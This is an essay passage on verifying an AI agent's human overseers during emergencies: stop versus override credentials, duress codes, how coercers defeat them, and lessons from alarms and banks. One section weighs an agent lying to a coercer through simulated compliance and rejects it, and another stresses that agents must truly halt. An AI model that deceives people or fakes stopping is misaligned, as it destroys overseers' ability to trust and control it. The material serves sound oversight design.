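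A hardware key uses a stored secret to answer a challenge from the login system. The overseer plugs it in or taps it against her phone. She cannot read the secret out to a convincing caller, because she never sees it. The usual failure is that she has left the key at home. Many keys also ask for a PIN, and some lock after too many wrong attempts. If she keeps the key in a drawer, the PIN is another code she uses about once a year and may forget.

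The overseer is less likely to have left her phone at home. It usually unlocks with a fingerprint or face match instead of a code, though it may require the passcode after a restart or several failed matches. But she types that passcode often, so by Gao and colleagues' reasoning she should remember it well.

Phones have a different weakness because they often need a network. NPSTC quotes a Hawaii state report that key officials could not reach each other during the alert because wireless networks were "saturated". An approval sent by text or call can fail when many people are using their phones at once. A hardware key plugged into a working computer does not need the mobile network, though reaching a remote agent still requires some connection.

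Pressing a physical button in a secured room is about the easiest thing to do in a panic, and the overseer's identity is checked when she enters, either by a person or by her pass. The button should trip the switch outside the model directly, so that it still works if the chat channel is down. Yue's dash to her Mac mini was a crude version of this.

An overseer can't press a button from another city, and a fire can put it out of reach of someone in the next corridor. An intruder who gets into the room can also press it. That is usually tolerable if the button only stops the agent, but not if it triggers an override, because a cleaner or visitor could then lift a spending cap. Being in the room should therefore count as one piece of evidence at most.

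### Voices, faces and colleagues

Voice is probably the worst of the seven credentials for an override, although it seems a natural choice for someone whose hands are shaking. Shouting raises the pitch of a voice and changes its vowels, and alcohol or a jaw injury can slur speech. Voice-matching systems learn mostly from ordinary speech, so these changes tend to lower the match scores of genuine users.

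In tests by Brümmer and colleagues, unusually clean recordings were enough to mislead one of the verifiers, and a scream over a bad phone line differs from ordinary speech much more than those recordings did. A buyer should ask for separate error rates for shouted and slurred speech, at the threshold the system will use.

Voice cloning also makes a voice check more likely to accept an impostor. Current software can copy an overseer's voice from a short recording, such as a voicemail greeting or a clip of a conference talk. Lowering the match threshold to accept the overseer when she is shouting would also let in more clones. NIST's rule against voice matching for logins seems right for overrides too, and a stop command doesn't need a voice match.

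People who judge a voice by ear have a similar problem. An impostor can blame anything that sounds wrong on the emergency, because a colleague would expect a poor line, tears and background noise. The colleague should hang up and call the overseer back on their registered number. This out-of-band check gets most of its protection from the number rather than the voice.

A face changes less than a voice under stress, but injury, smoke or a smoke mask can hide it. A face is also a poor credential under coercion, because an attacker can hold a phone up to the overseer's face without getting her to say or remember anything. Checking that her eyes are open only helps if she thinks to close them.

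Recognition by a colleague is slower than any of these and depends on somebody being awake, but it works very well in person. The survival-school officers who failed to pick out their interrogators were trying to recognise strangers, which is much harder than recognising a workmate of five years. Unlike a key or code, a colleague can also ask the overseer why she wants the safeguard lifted, and may notice that she is drunk or keeps glancing at someone off camera.

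A colleague's approval can fail as a check when the overseer outranks that colleague. A junior engineer who gets a call from a furious director at midnight may approve the order without really checking anything. It is better to name approvers who do not report to the overseer, and to tell them in writing that she will not hold a refusal against them.

### What to require for each command

For stop commands, an operator should rely on possession of a device or presence at a location, preferably offering both, and should not require a code for either. An overseer who is away from the building can use a paired phone, and one whose phone is dead or has no signal can use a button on site.

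An override needs two credentials that fail for different reasons. If an overseer keeps her hardware key and phone in the same handbag, forgetting the bag locks her out, and a thief who takes it gets both. A key on her person and a colleague in another building are a much better pair, since a single theft, injury or threat is unlikely to affect both.

Requiring two credentials also makes a genuine overseer more likely to fail verification, but registering a third reduces that risk. Suppose each credential is unavailable one time in ten, independently of the others. If she registers two and needs both, she fails 19% of the time. If she registers three and any two will do, she fails 2.8% of the time. The third credential weakens security only slightly. If an impostor has an independent 1% chance of obtaining each credential, his chance of getting enough of them rises from 0.01% to 0.03%.

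This arithmetic assumes that the credentials are lost or stolen independently, so it doesn't hold if she keeps two of the three in her handbag. She then can't give the order when she is without the bag, which is 10% of the time, and a thief with a 1% chance of stealing the bag has a 1% chance of being able to give the order. That is about a hundred times worse for security than the plain pair. Operators should therefore ask where people actually keep their credentials, since product specifications don't include this.

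For most offices, a sensible set of credentials would be a hardware key, a registered phone kept apart from the key, and confirmation by a named colleague. A practised code could replace one of these. It should not be the only alternative to a lost key, because the overseer most likely to need it would have just had a shock and might not remember it.

The fallback for when she cannot produce any two credentials should not rely on memory either. Security questions are a poor choice because an attacker can easily look up a mother's maiden name, and she would have to recall the name of a first pet and spell it correctly. A guard or receptionist could instead check her face against a staff record and hand her a spare key in a sealed envelope, which is slow but works even if she has forgotten everything. Having a deputy give the order is usually quicker. The deputy should use their own name and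 credentials, because using hers would leave a false record of who lifted the safeguard.

People also have to know that the fallback exists. During the Hawaii alert, the emergency agency's staff had access to a government service that gives their calls priority on crowded networks. According to NPSTC, the FCC found no sign that the service was broken, but no one at the agency reported using it in the 38 minutes before the correction went out.

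## How duress codes work and where they fail

A *duress code* is a credential that appears to work normally but secretly signals that someone is coercing its user. It lets the finance manager with a robber behind her call for help while seeming to obey. The code triggers a hidden reaction, such as a silent alarm, and a visible response, which should look the same as the response to an ordinary login. If the hidden reaction fails, nobody comes to help, and if the visible response looks odd, the robber learns that she has tried to trick him.

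Most home alarms with a duress feature use two codes, one real and one for duress. This system works against some coercers but fails badly against others, including a robber who wants an agent to move money.

### What the coercer can do

Clark and Hengartner (2008) found very little published analysis of duress codes, so in *Panic Passwords* they set out what a competent coercer could do. They assume he knows how the system works but not the secret codes. He can watch the victim type a code, or type it himself. Unless the system prevents it, he can make her log in repeatedly with a different code each time. He can also make her write down all her codes and then choose one at random himself, so that she cannot steer him towards the duress code.

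These assumptions are pessimistic, since many robbers have never heard of duress codes. But someone who targets a finance manager to gain access to her company's agent has probably read about them, and vendors describe their duress features on public help pages.

Four further things vary from case to case:

- How long the coercer can keep up the pressure. A robber may have an hour, while an employer or a violent partner may have months.
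- What the system does on receiving the code. It can change only the hidden reaction, only the visible response, or both.
- What the coercer wants. A burglar who could not escape in time needs to avoid the alarm altogether. A thief who is sure of getting away may not mind three alarms if one of his four attempts produces real money.
- Whether the coercer is trying to detect a duress code, or the user is trying to prove that she has not used one. The second case covers bribery. Someone who buys a vote, or buys access to a company's agent from a corrupt employee, cannot be sure that the code he paid for is the real one.

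The table shows how often a coercer who exploits all of this gets what he wants, assuming the victim does not give away which code is which.

| Scheme | Must avoid the alarm | Wants one genuine result, has little time | Wants one genuine result, has months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passwords | Half the time | Always | Always |
| Two passwords with a lock | Half the time | Half the time | Always, once the lock expires |
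| Any other password signals duress | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
| Five dictionary words, or five clicks | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

### Two passwords, and a lock

Suppose an office worker's entry code is 4071 and her duress code is 4017. A burglar forces her to let him in. She types 4017, the door opens, and the alarm company receives a silent signal. Making her type the other code as well would not help him, because the alarm company already has the signal.

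The burglar does better to make his victim write down both her real code and her duress code, then pick one at random. He can't tell them apart, but he will pick the real one half the time. She can't protect herself by writing down an invented code, because it would produce an error and he would know she had lied. If she had three duress codes, his chance would fall to one in four, but she would have to remember three codes she never uses. Clark and Hengartner think that even a 50% chance of arrest would deter most burglars.

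A system with one normal password and one duress password fails against an attacker who needs only one genuine result. In one example, a thief forces a woman to use a cash machine that issues marked notes if she enters her duress PIN. He makes her withdraw money twice, with a different PIN each time. One of the two bundles must be unmarked, and he can work out which one later.

Clark and Hengartner's remedy is to lock the account whenever someone uses both codes within a set time. If the victim enters one code at 2:00 and the thief makes her enter the other at 2:05, the account locks until long after he has to leave. The account locks regardless of which code came first, so the thief can't tell from the lock whether he already has real money. The duress code alone shouldn't lock the account, because he could threaten to hurt her if it locked. He can still toss a coin before the first withdrawal,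 which is why the table gives him half.

The lock gives away the duress code if the thief knows that the account holder recently used her real one. If she used it at 1:45, any code that locks the account at 2:00 must be the duress code. An overseer who follows the earlier advice to use the same code for emergencies and everyday work will have logged in recently on most working days, so the lock would protect her mainly at night and at weekends.

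Typing errors cause trouble in both versions. Swapping two neighbouring digits is a common mistake, and in the office example it turns the real code into the duress code. The door opens as usual, so the worker doesn't know she has called the police. With the lock, she might notice the mistake, retype the code correctly, and find that she has locked herself out.

An operator can prevent most accidental duress entries by choosing a duress code that differs from the real one in more digits. If codes have six digits, each digit has a 5% chance of being mistyped, and all wrong digits are equally likely, an overseer will accidentally enter a duress code that differs in one digit about once in 230 logins. If the code differs in two digits, and not just by swapping them, the rate falls to about once in 40,000.

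### Any other password

A coercer with months to spare can wait out a lock and eventually exhaust a short list of duress codes, so the victim needs a practically endless supply. The simplest way to provide one is to treat every password except the real one as a duress signal. She can then write down fifty false passwords and let him choose at random as often as he likes.

The drawback is that every typing error becomes a silent alarm. At the same 5% error rate, an overseer would set one off on about a quarter of her first tries at a six-digit code, and the system would appear to accept every try. In Clark and Hengartner's voting example, a voter can vote several times to be safe, since the server discards any ballot cast under a wrong password. An overseer lifting a safeguard has no equivalent option, because she can't tell which of her orders counted.

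A usable scheme therefore also needs many passwords that produce an ordinary error message, mixed in among the duress codes so that a slip usually causes an error instead of a false alarm. Clark and Hengartner propose a password made of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else is an error. If the user types "gardrn" for "garden", they see an error and try again. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 73 bits of security, far too many to guess. A slip can still turn "cat" into "car" and signal duress, so short words are a poor choice, and Clark and Hengartner relied only on intuition in expecting the scheme to catch many errors.

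Another version uses pictures. The user clicks on one spot in each of five images, and a rule she can remember, such as "click on a face", defines which spots are valid. Clicking her own five faces logs her in, clicking any other faces signals duress, and clicking the background is an error. She doesn't have to type, but shaking hands can still make her click the wrong spot.

The long passphrase is hard to enter in a hurry. Five words of six letters make 30 characters, and at a 5% error rate per character, only 21% of first tries would be error-free. Strangers can also raise false alarms, because anyone who knows an overseer's username can type five words at random. An operator could prevent that by accepting the passphrase only from a registered device.

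Clark and Hengartner mention another arrangement, reportedly used at some US government agencies, in which entering the right password with the wrong PIN signals duress. This is easier to remember, but an accidental mistake in the PIN raises a false alarm, and signaling duress requires the victim to reveal her real password.

All of these schemes depend on a frightened person doing something she has hardly ever done. In a cryptography mailing list exchange that Gutmann (2025) continued in *When your security is too secure*, Jon Callas objects that people under duress are the most likely to make an error, particularly with a code they have never rehearsed. One alternative is for the system to detect her fear directly. Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016), in *Chill-Pass*, explored a login based on the body's response to intensely pleasurable music, hoping that stress would disrupt that response.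 A login that fails under stress seems unsuited to emergency commands, because nearly every overseer who needs to give one is stressed and very few are being coerced.

### Duress codes in phones and wallets

Interest in duress codes has grown with physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders, which the codes might help against. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counts 72 such attacks in 2025, up from 41 the year before. The term "wrench attack" comes from the idea that threatening someone with a wrench is easier than breaking the encryption.

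People also say they want duress codes. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) presents a survey of 281 people from the IT University of Copenhagen. The respondents favoured duress passwords for critical societal systems and institutions, because a successful attack on them could do so much harm, and for personal accounts such as banking. In a reader poll by Android Authority, almost 98% wanted a duress PIN, a decoy PIN or both on Android phones. Readers who vote in such a poll are hardly typical, and neither result shows that people could use the codes correctly when frightened. The Copenhagen survey gives some support for putting duress codes on agents that control payments or public services before agents that sort mail.

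The hardware wallet Coldcard comes close to the textbook design. According to Coldcard, entering the duress PIN opens a separate decoy wallet, nothing unusual appears on the screen, and nobody can reach the main wallet from the decoy. The company tells owners to make the decoy plausible by keeping some bitcoin in it that they are willing to lose.

A wallet with a duress PIN still has two passwords, and each produces a different visible response. A robber who knows the product can demand a second PIN, see a different balance and conclude that one of the wallets is a decoy. Clark and Hengartner found no general solution to this problem. To prevent it, the system would need an endless supply of convincing fakes. If the fakes come from a small set, they eventually repeat while the real data does not, so a coercer can keep demanding new codes and discard anything that appears twice.

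Casa, which sells a competing product based on several keys, adds that a decoy wallet with no recent transactions may look suspicious, and that a robber who gets a small sum may decide there is more to take. It also acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence on whether decoys help or hurt. A duress PIN does not protect against thieves who never meet the owner. Fortune (2026), for example, reports that hackers emptied some Coldcard customers' accounts by guessing the wallet's predictable recovery phrases.

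GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, has a duress PIN that makes the phone's data permanently unrecoverable, even by someone who has the correct PIN. GrapheneOS explains that the phone's ordinary protection doesn't depend on this feature. But the phone visibly behaves abnormally when the duress PIN is entered. At Atlanta airport in January 2025, a border officer entered a PIN that a traveller, Samuel Tunick, had given him. According to a court filing quoted in *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN case* (Remillard, 2026), the screen "went blank, flashed several times", and the phone seemed to restart. A code like this protects the data, but its owner is still with the person who saw the phone erase it.

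Prosecutors charged Tunick with destroying property to prevent its seizure, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ charges U.S. activist for using ‘duress’ passcode to wipe phone* calls the case the first of its kind the organisation has seen. An officer typed the code, but Welty, in *Giving Police a Duress Code Instead of a Passcode to a Phone*, doubts that this helps the defence, because the law covers anyone who "takes any action" to keep property from the government. Remillard argues that the law protects the government's custody of an object, and that nobody alleges any damage to the phone itself. The court scheduled written arguments through 23 October 2026, according to WABI's *Activist faces federal charge after airport phone search* (2026).

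Whatever the court decides, the case is a warning to anyone designing a duress response for an agent, because the person demanding access may be a police officer with a warrant. Holding orders back and preserving every record, rather than deleting data, lets people determine later whether the demand was lawful.

Erasing data may not protect the victim from a robber either. The pseudonymous user1 (2026) points out in *A design bar for coercion-resistant custody, and where duress features land against it* that wallet makers who offer an erase PIN also tell customers to keep a backup. The robber can infer that a backup exists and that only the owner can now lead them to it. The owner cannot prove that they have forgotten the secret or hold no copy of it.

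Specter argues in *On Deniability and Duress* that a duress feature has to come built into every phone, because unusual software on a journalist's phone is itself suspicious. A company should likewise give a duress code to every overseer of an agent, since a robber will know whom to suspect if only the finance director has one.

### A coerced override, step by step

The finance manager's company has an agent that can pay invoices up to $5,000, and the robber wants her to lift that limit and have the agent send $400,000 to his account. He has perhaps an hour, needs only one genuine payment, and wants to know whether she is tricking him. According to the table, he is certain to succeed against two passwords if the duress code is all that protects the money. Protecting the money therefore has to depend more on how the agent responds than on the code.

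A silent alarm is not enough if the agent also lifts the limit and pays, because the money will be gone in seconds, before the police can arrive. Raising an alarm while fully complying suits orders that someone can reverse afterwards, such as changing a calendar or pausing a mailing.

With limited compliance, the agent pays only $5,000. This resembles Coldcard's decoy and an old patent, cited by Clark and Hengartner, for a cash machine that reduces the available cash when a customer signals duress. The $5,000 is a reasonable price for the company to pay for the manager's safety if it persuades the robber to leave, but that isn't guaranteed.

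With simulated compliance, the agent reports that it has sent $400,000 when it has sent nothing. But the robber can check. If the payment should be instant and his accomplice is watching the receiving account, he will find out in less than a minute, while he is still in the room. Marked banknotes work in Clark and Hengartner's example because the thief can't recognise them on the spot. Simulation is safest when the coercer won't find out until after he has left.

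Delay removes the need to pretend, but it can put the victim in more danger. Suppose large payments go out automatically at nine the next morning unless the manager cancels them. The robber then has a strong reason to keep her away from a phone until nine. User1's rule is that a design should leave an attacker either no feasible path or a decisive one, "never a slower one." The power to block the payment has to belong to somebody the robber can't reach. A colleague in the same building doesn't qualify, because the robber could coerce them too.

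So the payment should need approval from a second overseer in another place and expire if that approval doesn't come. The manager can't speed up or cancel the payment, so the robber gains nothing by continuing to hold her. The robber may not believe this, so the company should explain it publicly and on the approval screen.

Put together, the sequence might run like this:

1. At 2:00 the manager types her duress code into the login page, which is separate from the agent's chat. The page accepts it exactly as it would accept the real one.
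2. The login software alerts the security desk and the second overseer through a channel that neither she nor the agent can read. An alert to her own inbox would be a disaster, because an agent with access to her mail might helpfully summarise it aloud.
3. The software that controls the agent's tools quietly restricts her session. The agent can still draft, calculate and prepare payments. It can't send money above the limit, delete anything for good or export confidential files, since nobody can take back a secret that the robber has read.
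4. The agent prepares the $400,000 payment and reports that it is waiting for a second approval. It would report the same after a real code.
5. The second overseer sees the alarm next to the request and leaves it pending. She doesn't ring the manager to ask whether she is all right.
6. The restriction stays until another overseer has met the manager in person. Her own login can't remove it, and neither can a password reset, because the robber could force her to do either.

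The fourth step provides most of the protection. The robber can make her log in with both codes, pick one at random or start again, and he will see the same message every time. Even if he gets the real code, the payment still needs approval from somebody he cannot threaten. The duress code is then needed only to bring help and to warn the approver against being persuaded, which is much easier than guarding the money.

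Clark and Hengartner's warning about resets also applies to setting the codes. An overseer should choose them in person, somewhere safe. Nobody should store them in the agent's instructions, memory or files, because a robber who can talk to the agent could then get them by asking.

Companies that have replaced passwords with hardware keys and fingerprints can use a different kind of duress signal. Specter suggests that a phone could treat a particular finger as the signal. If one finger unlocked the phone normally and the other nine signalled duress, a robber who chose a finger at random would succeed one time in ten, unless he had seen the owner unlock the phone before.

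### Should an agent deceive the coercer?

Simulated compliance means an agent lies to someone, and there are good reasons not to build agents that do this. A model trained to lie convincingly on a secret signal has learned a skill its overseers would not want it to use on them. Askell and Carlsmith rule out lying by Claude, even when it objects to an order to stop.

A duress signal sent by mistake could also do damage. Someone who opens a decoy wallet by accident sees the wrong balance and tries again, but an agent that simulates compliance gives its overseer no such clue. Suppose an engineer pushing a repair to a failing payment system mistypes her code and enters the duress code instead. The agent tells her that the repair is live, and she moves on while the system stays down. This is worse than an ordinary false rejection because she doesn't know her command was rejected, so she won't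 look for another way in.

One reply is that the overseer authorised the deception when she set up the code, knowing what it does. She would be dismayed if the agent told the robber the truth.

That is a good answer to the charge that the agent is acting against her. It works less well for other people who may rely on the agent's reports, such as a supplier who is told that his money is on its way. It also fails for the engineer, who agreed to mislead a robber but not to be misled herself.

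The operator can also build the duress system outside the model. The login and permission software would handle the signal, and the model would truthfully report whatever its tools returned. If a coercer asked whether the session was restricted, the model couldn't reveal it because it would have no information about the restriction.

But if the tools return invented results, the operator is still deceiving the robber and is now deceiving the model too. A capable model might check the bank balance after the supposed payment, find it unchanged, and say so in front of the robber. To prevent this, the operator would have to fake the balance, the confirmation email and the ledger, and someone would later have to remove the false entries from the records.

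On balance, an agent should not report that it has done something it hasn't. The operator can get most of the benefit of a false report from messages that are true whichever code the overseer used, such as "Waiting for a second approval". The agent can also truthfully report a deletion if it always moves deleted files to a store that only a different overseer can empty, and tells everyone that it works this way. A coercer who wants evidence gone will see it disappear from the folder, and the company can restore it the next day.

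The system still conceals the alarm, as a bank does when a teller presses the button under the counter, but that is much less deceptive than reporting a payment that was never made. The engineer who mistypes her code is also better off, because she can see that her repair is waiting and not yet live, and can get a colleague to push it.

### When the coerced order is to stop

A coerced stop is different because the agent should actually obey it. Stopping usually does little harm. Pretending to stop would be dangerous because the overseer, even under threat, may be right that the agent is misbehaving. And if agents sometimes only pretended to stop, no overseer could be sure that a stop had worked. If the stop would switch off a safeguard, such as the ward alarm or the fraud screen, it counts as an override and the steps above apply.

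A stop command should not require a code, so the overseer has nowhere to enter a duress code. A secret stop phrase could carry the signal, but people who are panicking type all sorts of phrases, and Yue tried three in two minutes. Adding a code to allow for a duress signal would slow down every genuine stop for the sake of a rare case. It is simpler to notify a second overseer of every stop, coerced or not, and to let a paired phone offer an optional duress signal, such as holding the stop button down for longer. The agent must still halt as soon as the button is touched, however long the overseer holds it.

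The coercer may want the agent stopped mainly so that he can make the overseer change its instructions and restart it under his control. Restarting does require strong proof, so she can use her duress code then. The login software should accept the code, raise the alarm and let the agent appear to restart normally while keeping its access restricted.

If the restrictions applied only after a duress code, a coercer could spot them by comparing a duress restart with a normal one. The operator can avoid this by putting the agent on probation after every emergency stop. For the first hour, for example, the agent can read and draft as usual, but payments, permanent deletions and changes to its own permissions need approval from an overseer at another location. After a genuine restart, this causes a short delay, and only for actions that could do lasting damage.

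Sending a duress signal should not take away the overseer's ability to stop the agent again. If the coercer restarts the agent, she may get one chance to reach her phone. If the system has locked her account to protect her, she won't be able to stop the agent, and it will keep running for him.

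## What alarm companies and banks learned about duress signals

Home and business alarms have offered duress codes for decades, and the police who respond to them complain mostly about accidental use. Banks considered a similar code for cash machines and decided against it, partly because they feared for customers' safety. The experience with alarms suggests that nearly all duress signals will be mistakes, so an operator should plan the response accordingly.

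### Emergency PINs that nobody installed

In 2009 the US Congress ordered a study of technology that would let customers threatened at a cash machine alert the police. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN, so the commission's staff had no results to measure.

The best-known proposal was the reversed PIN. A customer whose PIN is 1234 would enter 4321, and the machine would silently alert the police. Joseph Zingher patented such a system in 1998 and spent years trying to sell it, but banks in Kansas turned down even a free trial. A false rumour spread that reversed PINs already worked. Anyone who tried one during a robbery would presumably have got a wrong-PIN error in front of the robber.

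Reversing a PIN does nothing if it reads the same backwards, such as 2222 or 4334. One in a hundred four-digit PINs is like this, and their owners would signal duress either never or at every withdrawal. Zingher's solution was to turn 2222 into 3333 and 4334 into 3443, but these customers would then have to remember a special rule. Another 9% of four-digit PINs have a less obvious problem because their first and last digits match but their middle digits differ. Reversing 4714, for example, gives 4174, which only swaps two neighbouring digits, a common typing mistake.

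The banks' main objection was that customers would fumble the code and get hurt. Bank of America pointed out that some of its customers had PINs of up to 12 digits, and worried that a robber might work out what they were trying to do. Wells Fargo thought customers might stall in the hope that the police would arrive. The commission's staff found no evidence for or against this danger. The banks also had a financial reason to object, since they would have had to pay for the system, but their fear is reasonable. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Robbery at Automated Teller Machines* warns that any delay makes robbers more nervous and so more likely to turn violent.

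The benefits of emergency PINs were doubtful too. Research from the 1990s suggested that most cash-machine robberies happened after the customer had withdrawn the money, when it was too late to enter one. In 2006, police reached only about a quarter of reported robberies within five minutes. The staff doubted that emergency PINs would be worth their cost, but considered the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion.

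An agent's overseer has one advantage, because a robber who needs her login has to threaten her before the money moves. But the police would respond no faster, which is another reason to hold the payment rather than rely on an alarm.

### Five hundred alarms in Oakland

In the early 1990s, police in Oakland, California, were worried about crime around cash machines and asked Wells Fargo to fit several of them with a simpler device, an emergency button. The buttons produced about 500 alarms in less than six months. None was legitimate, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons.

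The bank gave no details of the causes, but the commission's staff suggested accidental presses, pranks and nervous customers who wrongly thought they were in danger. In Sharon Hill, a Pennsylvania borough with a button on its only outdoor cash machine, most people who pressed it thought it would call customer service or a teller. The borough could not identify any press that involved a crime.

SafeAlert Systems, which supplied the Oakland buttons, later changed them to work only after a customer had inserted a card. It claimed that this greatly reduced false alarms, which is plausible because passers-by could no longer set off the buttons.

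The Oakland pilot is only indirect evidence about duress codes, because anyone in the street could press its buttons, while a code can be entered only at a login page. A robber can also see a customer reach for a button, and SafeAlert advises people to wait until the robber has left. The pilot is more relevant to an agent's emergency button, which needs a label that describes exactly what it does, even in a secured room.

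### What alarm rules allow

The False Alarm Reduction Association's *FARA Positions Manual* gives the strictest advice on duress codes. The association, whose members mostly work for police forces and other public agencies that deal with false alarms, wants alarm companies to limit duress codes to users who can "demonstrate an extreme need", to stop offering panic buttons that work with a single press, and to call the site before asking for police.

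The False Alarm Reduction Association's *Appropriate Use of Duress, Hold-Up and Panic Alarms* includes people who look after large sums of money among those who may need a duress code. By that standard, an overseer who can lift a payment limit qualifies, but one whose agent sorts mail probably doesn't. A company can reconcile this with giving every overseer a code, which keeps a robber from singling one out, by deciding agent by agent. It would give codes to everyone who oversees the payments agent but not to people who oversee only the mail agent.

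The US alarm industry also has a voluntary standard for reducing false alarms, ANSI/SIA CP-01. The public review draft of the Security Industry Association's *SIA CP-01-2019* (2019) requires the duress feature to be off by default. The draft also forbids alarm systems from deriving the duress code from an existing code, for example by adding a digit, and from accepting the same code for two purposes.

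However, the draft does not prohibit a duress code that differs from the normal code by one digit. It bars the system from changing 1234 to 1235 automatically, but a user can still choose 1235. The suggested test for duress codes checks only that the system rejects exact duplicates. A system could therefore pass even if its owner could summon armed police by mistyping one digit.

Some alarm panels derive the duress code from the user's normal code. Keenfinity's *How to work with duress passcodes* describes an option in which users signal duress by adding 1 to the last digit of their normal code. If 1234 is in use, the panel rejects 1232, 1233, 1235 and 1236 as new codes. This keeps one user's normal code from being another's duress code, but it doesn't stop the owner of 1234 from typing 1235 by mistake. An alarm manual on ManualsOnline describes the same rule and warns that codes ending in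 9 cannot signal duress.

*Duress-Type Alarms False Alarm Prevention Tips*, from the Hamilton Police Service in Ontario, reports that some systems form the duress code by reversing the last two digits of the normal code, and that users often mix up those digits without knowing the feature is active. Many learn that they have sent a duress alarm only when the fine arrives. The police recommend a separate code for the few people who need one.

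### When the alarm company calls back

Calling the site first would catch many of these mistakes, but it can expose the person the code is supposed to protect. Suppose the finance manager enters her duress code with a robber beside her, and a minute later the phone rings. If she tells the caller that everything is fine, the alarm company may cancel the response. If she hesitates, the robber may guess that she entered the code, and a robber who knows how alarm companies work might guess as soon as the phone rings.

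The False Alarm Reduction Association's manual is unclear about whether alarm companies should call before dispatching police to a duress signal. In a list that covers both duress codes and panic buttons, it recommends a call before dispatch "on all signals received from these devices". Elsewhere it recommends at least two calls before any police dispatch, "except for duress and hold-up alarms". "These devices" may mean only the buttons, which would remove the contradiction, but an alarm company could easily read the list as an instruction to call after a duress code too, when the person answering may be a hostage.

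Some police forces respond to an ordinary burglar alarm only after someone has confirmed signs of a crime. Exempting duress alarms from this check can encourage people to misuse them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Summary of Responses to False Burglar Alarms* advises these forces to exempt duress alarms, but also to charge for false ones and to prohibit companies from classifying ordinary alarms as duress. Impatient engineers could similarly misuse an AI agent's duress signal if it got them a faster answer than a normal request.

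### One alarm in 390

Accidental duress signals outnumber real ones because people enter codes far more often than they are robbed. Suppose there is one crime for every 3.5 million cash-machine transactions, 90% of victims manage to use a duress code, and customers enter it by accident once in 10,000 transactions. Those 3.5 million transactions would produce, on average, 0.9 real alarms and 350 false ones, so about one alarm in 390 would be real.

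The crime figure is very rough. It dates from the 1990s and covers all crime at cash machines, including cases where nobody could have used a code. ATM Marketplace attributes it to the American Bankers Association and also gives a rival estimate of one crime per 2 million transactions. The other two figures are assumptions. The table shows how the result changes as each figure varies on its own.

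| Change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 390 |
| One crime per 2 million transactions | 1 in 223 |
| 45% of victims use the code | 1 in 780 |
| One accidental entry per 230 transactions | 1 in 17,000 |
| One accidental entry per 40,000 transactions | 1 in 98 |

The two accidental-entry rates are the earlier estimates for duress codes that differ from the real code by one digit and by two digits. For at least half the alarms to be real, customers could accidentally enter the duress code no more than once in 3.9 million transactions.

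Police records for ordinary burglar alarms show a similar imbalance. The police chief of Atherton, California, reported in *Residential False Alarm Responses* (McCulley, 2018) that officers attended 1,077 home alarms in 2016, all of them false. Only nine alarms in ten years had led to a burglary investigation.

Newer figures from Maryland show that an area can have far fewer false alarms without the remaining alarms becoming more likely to be real. The Montgomery County Police Department's *False Alarm Reduction Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024) puts the rate at 0.10 false alarms per registered user in 2023, down from 1.44 in 1994. The county credits strict enforcement of its alarm law, including fees and refusing to respond to alarms whose owners break the rules. But officers responded to about 8,800 alarms in 2023, and nearly all were false. The county still sends police to panic and duress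 signals even when it refuses an owner's other alarms.

Neither set of records gives a separate false-alarm rate for duress codes, which is the figure an operator would most like to have.

Montgomery County estimates that each alarm response costs $137 in police time. If one alarm in 390 were real, responding to the false alarms would cost about $53,000 for each real one. That might be worth paying to rescue someone, but officers who have attended hundreds of false alarms may not hurry to the next one.

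### Banking apps try again

Duress codes have since reached banking apps. South Africa's Discovery Bank introduced one in March 2025, amid fears of criminals forcing people to unlock their phones and transfer money (McLeod, 2025, *Discovery Bank launches panic code to combat banking app kidnappings*).

Discovery Bank's customers can hide accounts in the app behind a security code. Luckhoff's *Discovery Bank launches panic code feature* (2025) explains that a customer who is forced to reveal these accounts enters a panic code instead. According to Discovery Bank's *Built-in protection for real life*, the app then looks normal to anyone watching, while the bank receives the customer's location, flags the account and alerts its fraud team. The bank's award entry, Qorus' *Silent Security Response* (2025), says that the code can also trigger an armed response.

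This design avoids some of the reversed PIN's problems. Customers use the code only when revealing hidden accounts, so a slip during an ordinary login shouldn't send a duress signal. The bank also controls the app, the code and the first response. A cash-machine system would have needed cooperation from what Wells Fargo called "literally thousands" of organisations, because people use their cards at other banks' machines. A company that runs its own agent has much the same control as Discovery Bank.

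The launch shows that a bank can build such a system, but not that it makes customers safer. Showing that it does would require counts of real and accidental alerts, and some record of what happened to the people who sent them. *A Duress-Enabled Mobile Banking System for Coercion-Resistant Transactions* describes a prototype that limits transfers and silently alerts the bank. The paper also reports tests of misuse and accidental activation, but the tests used scenarios, so they cannot show how often real customers would make mistakes.

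Public demand for duress PINs seems strong, at least after a well-publicised robbery. WeeTracker's *An Unusual Effort By Banks To Save Nigerians In Duress Faces Complications* (2025) describes calls for a duress PIN in Nigeria after robbers held a man in Lagos at gunpoint and took 2.6 million naira through his banking app.

Revolut, a financial technology company, chose a method that doesn't require customers to remember a secret signal. EMARKETER's *Revolut debuts ‘street mode’ feature to protect users from transfer mugging* reports that customers who are away from their trusted locations must wait an hour and pass a biometric check before they can transfer money. A thief who grabs an unlocked phone and runs will probably get nothing, but a kidnapper could hold the customer for the hour.

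### Planning for mostly false alarms

A company with an AI agent will have far fewer logins than a network of cash machines, so it can tolerate a low share of real alarms if the total number of alarms stays small. Suppose 20 overseers each log in 250 times a year. If they entered the duress code by accident once per 10,000 logins, the company would have one false alarm every two years and could treat every alarm as real. If the duress code differed from the normal code in only one digit, the error rate used above would produce about 22 false alarms a year, and the people answering them would soon assume that the next was also a mistake. If the codes differed in two digits, the company could expect one false alarm every eight years.

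The alarm rules also bear on the earlier suggestion that an overseer could signal duress by holding the stop button down longer. The False Alarm Reduction Association accepts a press of at least two seconds as a safeguard against accidents, but the CP-01 draft requires two actions instead. The draft's rule seems better because a panicking overseer may well keep her thumb on the button. She would be less likely to tap a second place on the screen by accident. The first touch would still need to stop the agent at once.

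Making a duress signal harder to send by mistake probably also makes it harder to send on purpose. Hamilton's police say people under duress often forget how to send one. That strengthens the case for requiring a second approval no matter which code the overseer enters.

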